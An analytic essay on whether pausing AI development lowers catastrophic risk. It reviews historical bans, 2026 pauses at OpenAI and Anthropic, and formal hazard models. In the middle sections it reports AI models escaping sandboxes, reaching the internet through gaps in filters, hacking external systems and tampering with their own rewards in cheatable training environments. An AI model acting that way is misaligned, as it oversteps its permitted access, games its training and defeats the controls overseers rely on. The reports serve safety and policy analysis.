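Heninger offers some explanations, which he calls speculative. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). Strict guidelines replaced the halt after the Asilomar conference in 1975, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also discourages investors and students, and students take longer to win back. Finally, a ban may reduce demand for an input the technology relies on, so that the input improves more slowly. Jet engines improved whether or not anyone was chasing speed records, because racing cars use practically none of the world's supply. AI developers, however, buy a large share of the kinds of chips they depend on.

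The point about partial lifting is the strongest of these, but it is a prediction about politics. It is not evidence about what would happen if a government lifted a pause completely on a fixed date, which is the case the formal models cover.

He also points to nuclear power, where construction costs fell through the 1960s and then rose as safety rules tightened. Advocates of looser rules hope to cut costs about tenfold, back to their 1960s level. Nobody expects the millionfold drop that the old trend would imply by now. One reader of the post argued instead that growth after deregulation would be slow at first and then speed up, because the nuclear industry lost workers and suppliers during the decades when it built little and would have to rebuild. An AI pause of a few months probably wouldn't cause a lab to lose much of its staff in this way, but one of several years might.

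Readers also suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. The Washington Naval Conference largely stopped the great powers from building new battleship fleets, while aircraft kept improving. When the United States entered the Second World War, it built aircraft carriers very quickly. One reader, counting each small escort carrier as 30 percent of a full-sized one, estimated that the US carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the war. Heninger found tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. A naval historian then persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mixed warships with support vessels and were off by a factor of ten in places. The war is a bigger problem than the data, because the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty. We therefore can't tell how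 much of the surge came from accumulated technology and how much from a sudden willingness to spend.

### Whether AI is different

In the main reply to Heninger, a commenter on the AI Impacts post suggests that many technologies develop no overhang because the bottleneck is research on the technology itself. A pause stops that research, so little accumulates. With AI, the scarce input may instead be compute, and the commenter expects its price to keep falling with or without a pause.

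This is a good reply if compute limits progress as strongly as Whitfill and colleagues assume. None of Heninger's cases has an input that is as important to the technology as compute is to AI and growing as fast. Even if a pause reduced orders for chips, the stock would keep growing. Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a rate similar to or slower than before. His survey is evidence against the assumption that a technology will quickly return to its old trend, but it is much weaker evidence against a partial catch-up.

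### OpenAI's two pauses

More direct evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted part of their development. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. RL trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

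OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on August 28. Astra was OpenAI's next flagship model, and the delayed runs were for future versions of Astra. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when the post appeared on September 1.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and work on customer products among the activities that continued. OpenAI examined its research workloads one at a time and moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments before other research. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources toward safety. OpenAI does not say in its own posts how much staff or compute it moved, but it does report that automated monitoring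 now adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference (running trained models) that it covers.

The September pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that this was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again.

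During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defenses. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from their sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, then resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying this was "11 days" after the pause began. That count starts on September 20, when OpenAI had stopped only one run, so the wider pause was shorter.

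OpenAI restarted training under tighter rules. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes a stored collection of web pages that agents now use instead of live websites. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access. As with recombinant DNA, some restrictions outlasted the halt. Outsiders have confirmed only part of the repair work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, had not verified the fixes.

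### Anthropic's pauses

In April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments, the simulated tasks on which its models train, for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that staff flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. In a separate security drive that began the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

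On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal evaluations too. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while engineers built an automated monitor for them. By August 31, Anthropic had resumed most RL, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed a better version of the monitor.

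A third interruption began in November, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and it had not ended by early December. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gives January as the earliest restart date.

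UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all. This research may also let Anthropic start the delayed large run with a better training recipe than it had in November. Of the laboratory pauses, this one comes closest to a ban on large training runs.

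### Measuring the effect on capability

Neither company has published a measurement of capability before and after one of these pauses, and no outside evaluator appears to have done so. *Path to Astra* reports test results, but they compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair test of catch-up would run the same evaluations on the model in training three times: when the pause began, when it ended and several weeks later. It would also record how much compute went to research at each point.

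New releases are weak evidence of how quickly development recovers after a pause. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the time it described its August pause, but *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on Anthropic's and OpenAI's measures, argues that the model had probably finished training well before. On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Outsiders therefore could not examine a model that might have shown how quickly development had recovered.

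Even careful measurements might have found nothing, because the pauses were so short. If compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, as in Gan's model, the expected boost at restart is small:

| Pause | Length | Extra compute at restart | Extra research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL on models for release | 2 weeks | 5 percent | 3 percent |
| OpenAI, largest RL run | At most 38 days, if the hold began with the July 21 disclosure | 16 percent | 7 percent |
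| OpenAI, September | At most 11 days | 4 percent | 2 percent |
| Anthropic, pretraining | 6 weeks or more | 17 percent or more | 8 percent or more |
| Gan's one-year pause | 12 months | 300 percent | 100 percent |

These figures assume that the chips stood idle or did other work during the pause, and that all of them returned to research afterwards. But OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers, which is more than any of its pauses would have added. OpenAI doesn't say how much of its total compute goes to monitored work, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its research restarted faster or slower than before. A one-year pause might also lead to safeguards that use more compute, which Gan's model doesn't include.

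The companies also chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to restart, so they could keep their most valuable work going. A mandatory pause would cover work that a company would rather not interrupt. Still, the episodes are mild evidence against Heninger's argument that a pause drives investors away. In November, after both companies had halted parts of their training, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, KTVU reports. Investors may react differently to a year without new models than to a few weeks.

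The evidence about safety work is better, though it comes from the companies themselves. Both companies found and repaired specific faults while part of their development was paused. To test whether one kind of fault matters, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that allowed cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The experiment makes it plausible that the April repairs removed some danger, but it doesn't show how much. Anthropic acknowledges that it still missed some flawed environments, and suspects that they contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July.

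## When does extra time for safety research lower total risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic found and fixed faults during their 2026 pauses, but customers kept using the labs' existing models, so some danger continued. A longer pause would involve the same trade-off. Gan isolates this trade-off by assuming that a lab coming out of a pause follows the same path it would have followed anyway, only later, with the same pace and safety share at every level of capability. This assumption removes capability catch-up, which has its own effects on risk, and leaves only the value of the extra time.

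### The value of a month

Let A be the cumulative hazard the lab would face from now until the end of the takeoff period. Let w be the monthly hazard during a pause, which is the state hazard of the model the lab already has. Let m be the safety knowledge that a month of pause adds.

A one-month pause costs about w, because step hazard stops but state hazard doesn't. The new knowledge multiplies every later hazard by e^(−m), which is roughly 1 − m when m is small, so it saves about mA. The month lowers total risk if

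mA > w.

Suppose the hazard ahead is 0.5, a month of safety research removes 4 percent of it, and pausing development for that month adds 0.01. The research removes 0.02, so the pause lowers the total hazard by 0.01. If pausing added 0.03 instead, the total would rise by 0.01, and the lab would do better to continue development even though its research was just as productive.

In a longer pause, the exposure shrinks as it goes on. Gan assumes that safety knowledge protects against the current model as well as later ones, so after u months the hazard of standing still has fallen from w to we^(−mu). Adding this up over a pause of δ months gives a total exposure of

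w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m.

When the lab resumes, it has mδ more safety knowledge than it would have had at the same capability. The hazard ahead is then Ae^(−mδ), a saving of A(1 − e^(−mδ)). Subtracting the saving from the exposure gives the change in cumulative hazard:

ΔH = −[(1 − e^(−mδ))/m] × (mA − w).

Gan interprets the term in square brackets as the pause's length in effective months. It is always less than δ because later months add less exposure than the first and also save less.

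Whether a pause raises or lowers total risk depends only on the sign of mA − w. The length of the pause changes only the size of the effect, because the hazard from resuming development and the hazard from pausing shrink by the same factor as the pause continues. If the first month lowers total risk, each further month does too.

This property depends on m staying constant and on new safety methods working on models already in use. The second condition may fail because a lab can't patch a stolen copy of a model, and some methods probably work only if applied during training. If exposure stayed at w throughout the pause, each further month would help less as A shrank, and eventually waiting would do more harm than good.

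### A year's pause at the start of takeoff

Gan's scenario gives values for a pause that begins at the start of the takeoff period. With safety research at its usual 5 percent of compute, the fitted yield gives m = 0.086 a month. The hazard ahead is A = 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The hazard during the pause is w = 0.00235 a month, half the hazard of full-speed development at that date.

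The first month of the pause therefore lowers later hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 ≈ 0.119 and adds 0.002, a net reduction of 0.117. Over twelve months, the knowledge gained multiplies later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.0861) ≈ 0.356. The total net reduction is (1 − 0.356)/0.0861 ≈ 7.48 times that of the first month, or 7.48 × 0.117 ≈ 0.875. Cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent. Only 0.018 of the remaining 0.511 comes from the pause itself.

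The pause leaves the risk unchanged when the yield is m = w/A = 0.00235/1.386 ≈ 0.0017 a month. That is about 2 percent of the fitted yield, so an early pause would raise the risk only if safety research were less than about a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. The table applies his formula to other yields, keeping the probability without a pause at 75 percent.

| Yield relative to the fitted value | Later hazard removed by a month of research | Probability of catastrophe after a 12-month pause |
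|---|---|---|
| Double | 15.8 percent | 17 percent |
| Fitted value | 8.3 percent | 40 percent |
| Half | 4.2 percent | 57 percent |
| One tenth | 0.9 percent | 72 percent |
| One fiftieth (break-even) | 0.2 percent | 75 percent |
| Zero | 0 percent | 76 percent |

A pause can easily pass the break-even point and still reduce risk only a little. At a tenth of the fitted yield, a year's wait lowers the probability by three percentage points. A government might reasonably think that gain too small to justify delaying AI's benefits by a year.

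The break-even yield is so low because, in Gan's scenario, the model is almost harmless at the start of the takeoff period and most of the danger comes in the last three months. If the same danger were spread evenly over the 18 months, with state hazard still making up half of it, w would be 0.0385 a month, and research would need about a third of the fitted yield for the pause to break even.

### Where the fitted yield comes from

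The 40 percent in this example was an input. Gan had no data on how much danger safety research removes, so he started from two risk figures that the AI Futures Project offered as an illustration, 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under regulation. He assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would achieve the same reduction, and solved his formula for the yield that would produce it. Putting that yield back into the formula returns 40 percent, so the calculation can't be evidence that pauses work.

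The yield depends on the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent. If the guess had been 60 percent, the same procedure would give a yield of 3.6 percent of later hazard a month, and if it had been 20 percent, the yield would be 14.5 percent.

The 40 percent is what hypothetical risk assessors might estimate under a safety-case regime, not under a pause. In that regime, outside assessors with employee-level access judge how much risk each company is running, and the government caps it. Companies could meet the cap partly without waiting, for example by switching to safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, withdrawing a model they had caught misbehaving, or spending more on monitoring. Gan's fit attributes the effect of all these measures to safety knowledge gained during a year of waiting, so its estimate of the yield is too high.

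But another difference makes the estimate too low. The AI Futures Project favors this regime partly because it would slow development late in the takeoff period, when existing models are more dangerous. Extra time then means more exposure to that danger, so research would have to achieve more to bring total risk down to 40 percent. It is hard to tell which error is larger. Gan calls the mapping a modeling assumption, and his algebra doesn't depend on it, but the size of the benefit does.

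### What waiting costs in other models

Gan's w includes only danger from AI, but a world that delays advanced AI is still exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and ordinary disease. In 2021, Damon Binder built a very simple model that includes such background risk. In that model, as Bostrom summarizes it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard rate.

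The result takes only a few lines to derive. Let b be the background hazard and p(t) the probability that a launch at time t goes well. The probability of surviving both the wait and the launch is e^(−bt)p(t), and this keeps rising as long as

p′(t)/p(t) > b,

where p′ is the rate at which p grows. To compare this with Gan's condition, write the danger of the launch as a cumulative hazard A, so that p = e^(−A). If research removes a fraction m of A each month, then p′/p = mA, and Binder's condition becomes mA > b. Gan credits his own condition to Binder and Bostrom. What he adds is that the cost of waiting comes from the current AI model, that it falls as knowledge grows, and that the regulator doesn't know how productive research is.

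For example, suppose the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the risk from launching falls at a rate of 10 percent a year. Waiting lowers total risk until the launch risk has dropped to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 percent. A government that put the risk to its own survival at 1 percent a year would launch once the launch risk fell to about 9 percent. A new safety technique could therefore lead that government to launch when humanity would do better to wait.

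Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as well. He asks what would be best for people who are alive today and sets aside the interests of future generations. In his simplest case, people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful launch would raise that to about 1,400 years by curing diseases and reversing aging. Each year of waiting then costs them a mortality risk of 1/40, or 2.5 percent. If the launch risk again falls at 10 percent a year, their life expectancy is highest if they wait until the risk is

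(0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.1) ≈ 19 percent,

where 0.0007 is the yearly mortality after a successful launch. The technology and the rate of safety progress are the same as in the 1 percent case, so the whole difference comes from what counts as a cost of waiting. Bostrom's earlier work shows that, when future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

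He also finds that an early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes acceptable, and if it is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk. The optimal wait is longest when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

In a different line of work, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner separate the risk that builds up over time from the risk that comes with progress. According to Gan, they show that faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still is not safe. In his notation, a world that learns nothing about safety faces a cumulative hazard of

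H = ∫ h(F)/(dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

with both integrals taken over the whole range of capability. Slower development increases the first, which is state hazard, and leaves the second, step hazard, unchanged. So without any learning, slowing down can only add danger.

How much risk extra time adds depends on how capable the models are during it. With no learning and no catch-up, a year's pause at the start of Gan's scenario adds 12 × 0.00235 ≈ 0.028 to cumulative hazard and raises the probability of catastrophe by less than a percentage point. He also considers a permanent slowdown that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and makes the takeoff period a year longer, which raises the probability by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. About eleven of the twelve extra months fall in the lower half of the capability range, but the one in the upper half accounts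 for more than half of the added risk because the models there are much more dangerous.

### Returns to safety compute

The 40 percent figure applies if safety research keeps its usual 5 percent of the lab's compute during the pause. The next table shows the results of Gan's formula for a one-year pause at the start of takeoff if the lab divides its compute differently.

| Use of compute during the pause | Learning relative to the usual rate | Probability of catastrophe |
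|---|---|---|
| All serves customers | 0.5 | 57 percent |
| Safety keeps 5 percent | 1 | 40 percent |
| Safety also gets the research share, for a total of 55 percent | 2.16 | 15 percent |
| All goes to safety | 2.74 | 9 percent |

Returns diminish quickly as safety research gets more compute. The first 5 percentage points of compute add 0.5 to the rate of learning, or 0.1 per point. The next 50, taken from capability research, add 1.16, or 0.023 per point. The last 45, taken from customers, add 0.58, or 0.013 per point. Most of the available benefit therefore comes from compute that a pause on capability research would free anyway. Cutting off every customer for a year would lower the probability by only six more percentage points.

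All of this follows from the learning formula that Gan chose without data. If all learning, rather than half, needed dedicated compute, moving the research share to safety would multiply learning by 3.3 and moving everything would multiply it by 4.5.

Some kind of diminishing returns seems likely, because experiments need people to design them and interpret the results, and a lab can't hire many good safety researchers in the week a pause begins. But Gan's takeoff period starts when AI can already do all of a lab's software engineering, so extra chips would also supply some of the labor. The lab would then rely on AI systems to help make AI safe while still unsure whether it could trust them.

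Returns may also diminish over time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, assumes that the chance of an aligned system rises with research time, but more and more slowly. Gan assumes that each month of a pause removes the same fraction of the remaining danger. Neither assumption is based on measurements.

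### Can researchers keep learning from the same models?

When the first prominent calls for a pause came in 2023, opponents doubted that extra time for safety research would lower total risk. They argued that alignment researchers learn by testing a method on a real system, correcting what goes wrong and trying again on the next system. During a pause, they said, researchers would have only models they could already control fairly well, and would run out of useful things to test. As evidence, they argued that the theories and toy experiments from before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study, did very little to make later models safe. They also thought that safety and capability research are almost inseparable, so stopping one would hold back the other.

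Safety research before 2020 is a weaker guide to the effects of a pause than it looks, because researchers then lacked capable models to study. A lab that paused now would have plenty, which is why Amodei thinks a slowdown would achieve more today than in 2023. Current models are also not easy to control, and researchers don't need a more capable model to explain, for example, why OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

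The objection is stronger against some pause designs than others. Anthropic once trained a model on tasks that allowed cheating, to see how it would behave afterward. This required compute and permission to train, but not a more capable model than those that already existed. A rule that reserved all compute for serving customers would have prevented the experiment.

The AI Futures Project suggests that a regulator need not try to separate safety research from capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with some exceptions, so their competitors would also benefit from any capability gains. They would have to devote about 5 percent of their compute to safety research at first, a share low enough to be tolerable even if they used it all on capabilities. The requirement could rise to 25 percent if it worked. The group acknowledges that companies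 might keep their best methods out of these experiments for fear of leaking them, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter.

Suppose the critics are right that research on a fixed set of models yields less and less new knowledge, and that the yield halves with every six months of pause. A year's pause would then produce about 54 percent as much knowledge as Gan assumes, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 56 percent rather than 40 percent. Even an indefinite pause would remove just over half of later hazard, so the probability could not fall below about 48 percent.

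What researchers learn may also stop applying as models change. Gan tests this for a year's pause in which safety takes over the research share. If half of the knowledge lost its value by the end of the takeoff period, the pause would leave a 31 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 15. (Research might also become more productive as models improve, which bears on when to pause.)

Slower learning and fading knowledge can remove much of the benefit of an early pause, but the pause would be harmful only if learning almost stopped or the models already in use were much more dangerous than Gan assumes.

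### Estimating what research achieves

A regulator would need to know at least a lower limit on the yield before promising both a cap on danger and a limit on delay. Gan considers a cap of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, with no milestone allowed to arrive more than twelve months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap takes ln 57 ≈ 4.05 units of knowledge. A lab that put all its compute into safety would gain 2.74 × 0.0861 ≈ 0.236 units a month, so it would need 17.2 months.

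The rule allows 30 months in total, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If the true yield is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, of the fitted value, no policy can meet both promises. Nobody knows whether the true yield is that low, because the fitted value comes from two illustrative guesses.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives some idea of the relevant range of time for safety work. It sorts strategies by how much political will they require and how much time they provide. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited compute.

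Treating these lead times as pauses at the start of Gan's takeoff period, with safety at its usual share, gives the following results.

| Time for safety work | Plan with that much time | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | C, shortest | 69 percent |
| 9 months | C, longest | 48 percent |
| 1 year | B, shortest | 40 percent |
| 3 years | B, longest | 8 percent |
| 10 years | A | 3 percent |

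These are not Greenblatt's estimates, and his Plan A would spread the ten years over a slow, controlled takeoff instead of holding capability still. The last row mostly shows how badly the formula extrapolates. With a constant yield, ten years of research would divide all later hazard by about 30,000, which is hard to believe of research on a fixed set of models. The fitted yield is a guess about roughly one year and probably shouldn't be used for much longer periods.

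The closest thing to data on the yield of safety research comes from tests of how often models misbehave with and without a safety measure, such as Anthropic's experiment with flawed training tasks. Converting such a result into Gan's units would also require knowing how much research went into the improvement and how often that kind of misbehavior leads to an irreversible loss of control. That frequency is especially hard to estimate because no such loss has ever happened.

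## When does faster development after a pause raise total risk?

The case for waiting has so far assumed that a lab resumes at its old pace, but with a year's worth of new chips it would probably go faster. Gan also isolates the effect of this extra speed. He sets the productivity of safety research to zero, so that the lab learns nothing from a pause, and lets compute keep growing while the lab waits.

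### A pause that teaches nothing

Without learning, a pause changes only how long a lab spends at each level of capability and leaves step hazard the same. The lab accumulates more state hazard at the level where it waits and less at every later level, because it crosses those levels faster than it would have without the pause.

Suppose the pause begins in month z, at capability F*, and lasts δ months. By the catch-up arithmetic for Gan's model, the lab's later speed, relative to full speed at the same capability, is

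r(F) = 1 + 2^(z/12)(2^(δ/12) − 1)/2^(t₀(F)/12),

where t₀(F) is the month in which a full-speed lab reaches capability F. For a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, r is 2 at the restart and falls to 1.35 by the end. The change in cumulative hazard is then

ΔH = δh(F*) − ∫ h(F)t₀′(F)[1 − 1/r(F)] dF,

with the integral running from F* to 1. The first term is the exposure while waiting. In the second, t₀′(F) is the number of months a full-speed lab spends per unit of capability, so h(F)t₀′(F) is the state hazard it accumulates there, and 1 − 1/r(F) is the fraction that the faster lab avoids. (If r is 2, the lab spends half as long at that level and avoids half of the state hazard.)

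Gan finds that waiting out a one-year pause adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, while the faster development afterwards subtracts 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent. Without the overhang, if compute had stayed constant, the same useless pause would have raised cumulative hazard by 0.028.

The result reverses for late pauses. By month 12.8 of an 18-month takeoff, the lab is a third of the way up the capability index, and the state hazard of its model is nearly ten times what it was at the start. Holding that model for a year adds as much risk as the faster development afterward removes.

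| Start of a 12-month pause | State hazard added while waiting | State hazard saved afterwards | Change in probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | −4.7 points |
| Month 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | None |
| Month 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | +7.7 points |

With a 36-month takeoff, a pause at the start lowers the probability by only 2.3 percentage points, and a pause that begins in month 30 or later does not lower it.

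These percentages depend on how one removes learning. In the main scenario, the full-speed lab learns about safety as it develops AI, which is part of why its risk is only 75 percent. If the lab learned nothing and every hazard function stayed the same, its risk at full speed would be 99.6 percent, and the early pause would lower it by less than half a percentage point. Gan therefore scales the hazards down until the risk at full speed is 75 percent again. The effect has the same sign with or without this scaling.

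### Why speed helps in this calculation

In Gan's calculation, the whole benefit comes from the burst of progress after a pause. This is odd because people who worry about a hardware overhang expect that burst to be the dangerous part. Gan notes that Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire, and that the AI Futures Project warns of a very fast takeoff if an international agreement leaves compute unused and then ends.

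The pause lowers total hazard partly because state hazard rises so steeply. With learning removed and the hazards rescaled, state hazard goes from 0.00235 a month for the first model to about 0.6 a month for the last, a factor of roughly 250. A lab therefore lowers its total hazard by spending an extra year with the first model in exchange for slightly less time with the last ones. If the same amount of state hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, at 0.0385 a month, the pause would add 0.46 while the lab waited and remove only 0.26 afterwards, so total hazard would rise by 0.20.

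The other reason, which matters more for the overhang debate, is how Gan treats step hazard. Gan makes monthly step hazard proportional to the pace of development, so a lab that moves twice as fast has twice the step hazard each month for half as many months. In this model, speed therefore never makes a step more dangerous.

Under this assumption, a lab that jumped instantly from the first milestone to the last would accumulate no state hazard. Only the step hazard of 0.693 would remain, so the probability of catastrophe would be 50 percent instead of 75, and the most abrupt takeoff possible would be the safest. This is hard to believe, because the lab would have no chance to study any intermediate models.

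Economists have met the same difficulty in general models of technology. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which danger depends only on a civilization's level of technology. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, and a sudden jump removes all the danger in the range it skips. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a similar growth model, a commenter objected that a sudden leap to the end of growth should involve a lot of risk, yet the model made extinction almost impossible, and asked why faster growth did not also raise the height of the hazard curve.

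Under the same accounting, slowing the end of a takeoff can greatly increase total risk. Gan considers a rule that researchers must work with the best AI model from 21 months earlier. The rule slows development most when the frontier has recently moved fastest, which is late in the takeoff. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points.

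### Danger that grows faster than speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider danger that comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. They assume this danger rises with the speed of development raised to some power. Leaving aside any policy response, faster progress lowers total risk if the exponent is below 1, doesn't change it if the exponent is exactly 1, and raises it if the exponent is above 1. The economist Charles Jones implicitly uses an exponent of 1 in what he calls a "Russian roulette" model, where each experiment carries its own chance of disaster regardless of how many others run at the same time. Gan's step hazard also has an exponent of 1.

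He acknowledges that a higher exponent could make catch-up dangerous, but he doesn't calculate how high it would have to be. The figures in the rest of this subsection are a new calculation using his equations and scenario, and they don't appear in his paper or in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

Write v for the pace of development, dF/dt, and let monthly step hazard be kv^b instead of kv. Dividing by v gives the step hazard per unit of capability,

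kv^(b−1).

If k is set at each level so that the full-speed lab faces the same hazard as before, a lab that crosses a level r times as fast faces r^(b−1) times the usual step hazard there. At b = 1 this factor is 1, so speed makes no difference. At b = 2 it is r, so a lab moving 40 percent faster has a 40 percent higher step hazard for the same gain in capability.

The table shows the one-year pause at the start with b = 2 and no safety learning, and splits the capability index into quarters. In each quarter, the full-speed lab accumulates as much state hazard as step hazard, because the scenario divides the danger evenly between them.

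| Part of the capability index | State hazard at full speed (step hazard is equal) | Average speed after the pause, relative to full speed | State hazard saved | Step hazard added at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.063 | 1.68 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| Second quarter | 0.110 | 1.46 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Third quarter | 0.190 | 1.39 | 0.054 | 0.075 |
| Fourth quarter | 0.330 | 1.36 | 0.088 | 0.119 |
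| Whole index | 0.693 | | 0.201 | 0.287 |

Readers can check any row of the table by hand. In the last quarter, for example, faster development adds 0.36 × 0.330 ≈ 0.119 of step hazard and saves (1 − 1/1.36) × 0.330 ≈ 0.087 of state hazard. These figures differ slightly from the table because they use an average speed. The savings in state hazard over all quarters total 0.201, as in Gan's paper.

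The pause now adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard while the lab waits and 0.287 afterwards, and removes 0.201, for a net increase of 0.114. This raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 percent. The break-even exponent is about 1.64. A one-year pause in which the lab learns nothing raises total risk if the exponent is above that value and lowers it if the exponent is below.

This threshold is higher than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 1 because they consider only the danger of developing technologies, whereas here the extra speed also reduces state hazard. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the balance between the two kinds of danger, and Gan chose the even split himself. The break-even exponent would be about 2.6 if state hazard made up three quarters of the full-speed total, but about 1.2 if it made up only a quarter. In the second case, a slight tendency for speed to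 cause accidents would be enough to raise total risk.

A bigger overhang also needs less convexity to do harm. Ignore the cost of waiting and suppose the lab is r times as fast at every level. With equal state and step hazard, it breaks even when

r^(b−1) + 1/r = 2.

The solution is b ≈ 1.75 at r = 1.4 and 1.58 at r = 2. It falls to 1.43 at r = 3.5, the restart speed if algorithms had also become three times as efficient during the pause. Faster development can remove at most the original state hazard, but the step hazard it adds has no upper limit.

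The same expression gives the safest speed for a lab that learns nothing. Its hazard at a given level is proportional to 1/r + r^(b−1), which is smallest when r^b = 1/(b − 1). The safest pace is 1.6 times full speed with b = 1.5, exactly full speed with b = 2, and 0.8 times full speed with b = 3. This agrees with the later version of the growth paper. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on that version, quotes its conclusion that the risk-minimizing rate of growth can be finite when danger rises more than proportionally with experimentation, but stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. The abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) adds that the safest rate "may easily be high".

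That conclusion can't be applied directly to AI labs, because these formulas leave out safety learning, which is the main reason for proposing a pause.

### Less time to learn on the way up

If safety research again reduces risk and receives its usual 5 percent of compute during and after the pause, a year of research multiplies every later hazard by 0.356 at the fitted yield. The faster pace would have to make later development about 2.8 times as dangerous to cancel that reduction (1/0.356 ≈ 2.8).

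But a lab that catches up after the pause loses part of the safety benefit. At the usual safety share, Gan's model adds the same amount of safety knowledge every month, however fast capability is advancing. A lab that resumes at its old pace reaches each milestone a year late, with a year's extra safety knowledge. A lab that catches up reaches the last milestone, the most dangerous model, only 5.2 months late, with only 5.2 months' extra knowledge.

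| Milestone | Extra months of safety research | Hazard remaining, counting only the extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the index | 12.0 | 36 percent |
| Halfway | 6.1 | 59 percent |
| End | 5.2 | 64 percent |

At the end of the takeoff period, then, a 1.6-fold increase in danger would be enough to cancel the benefit.

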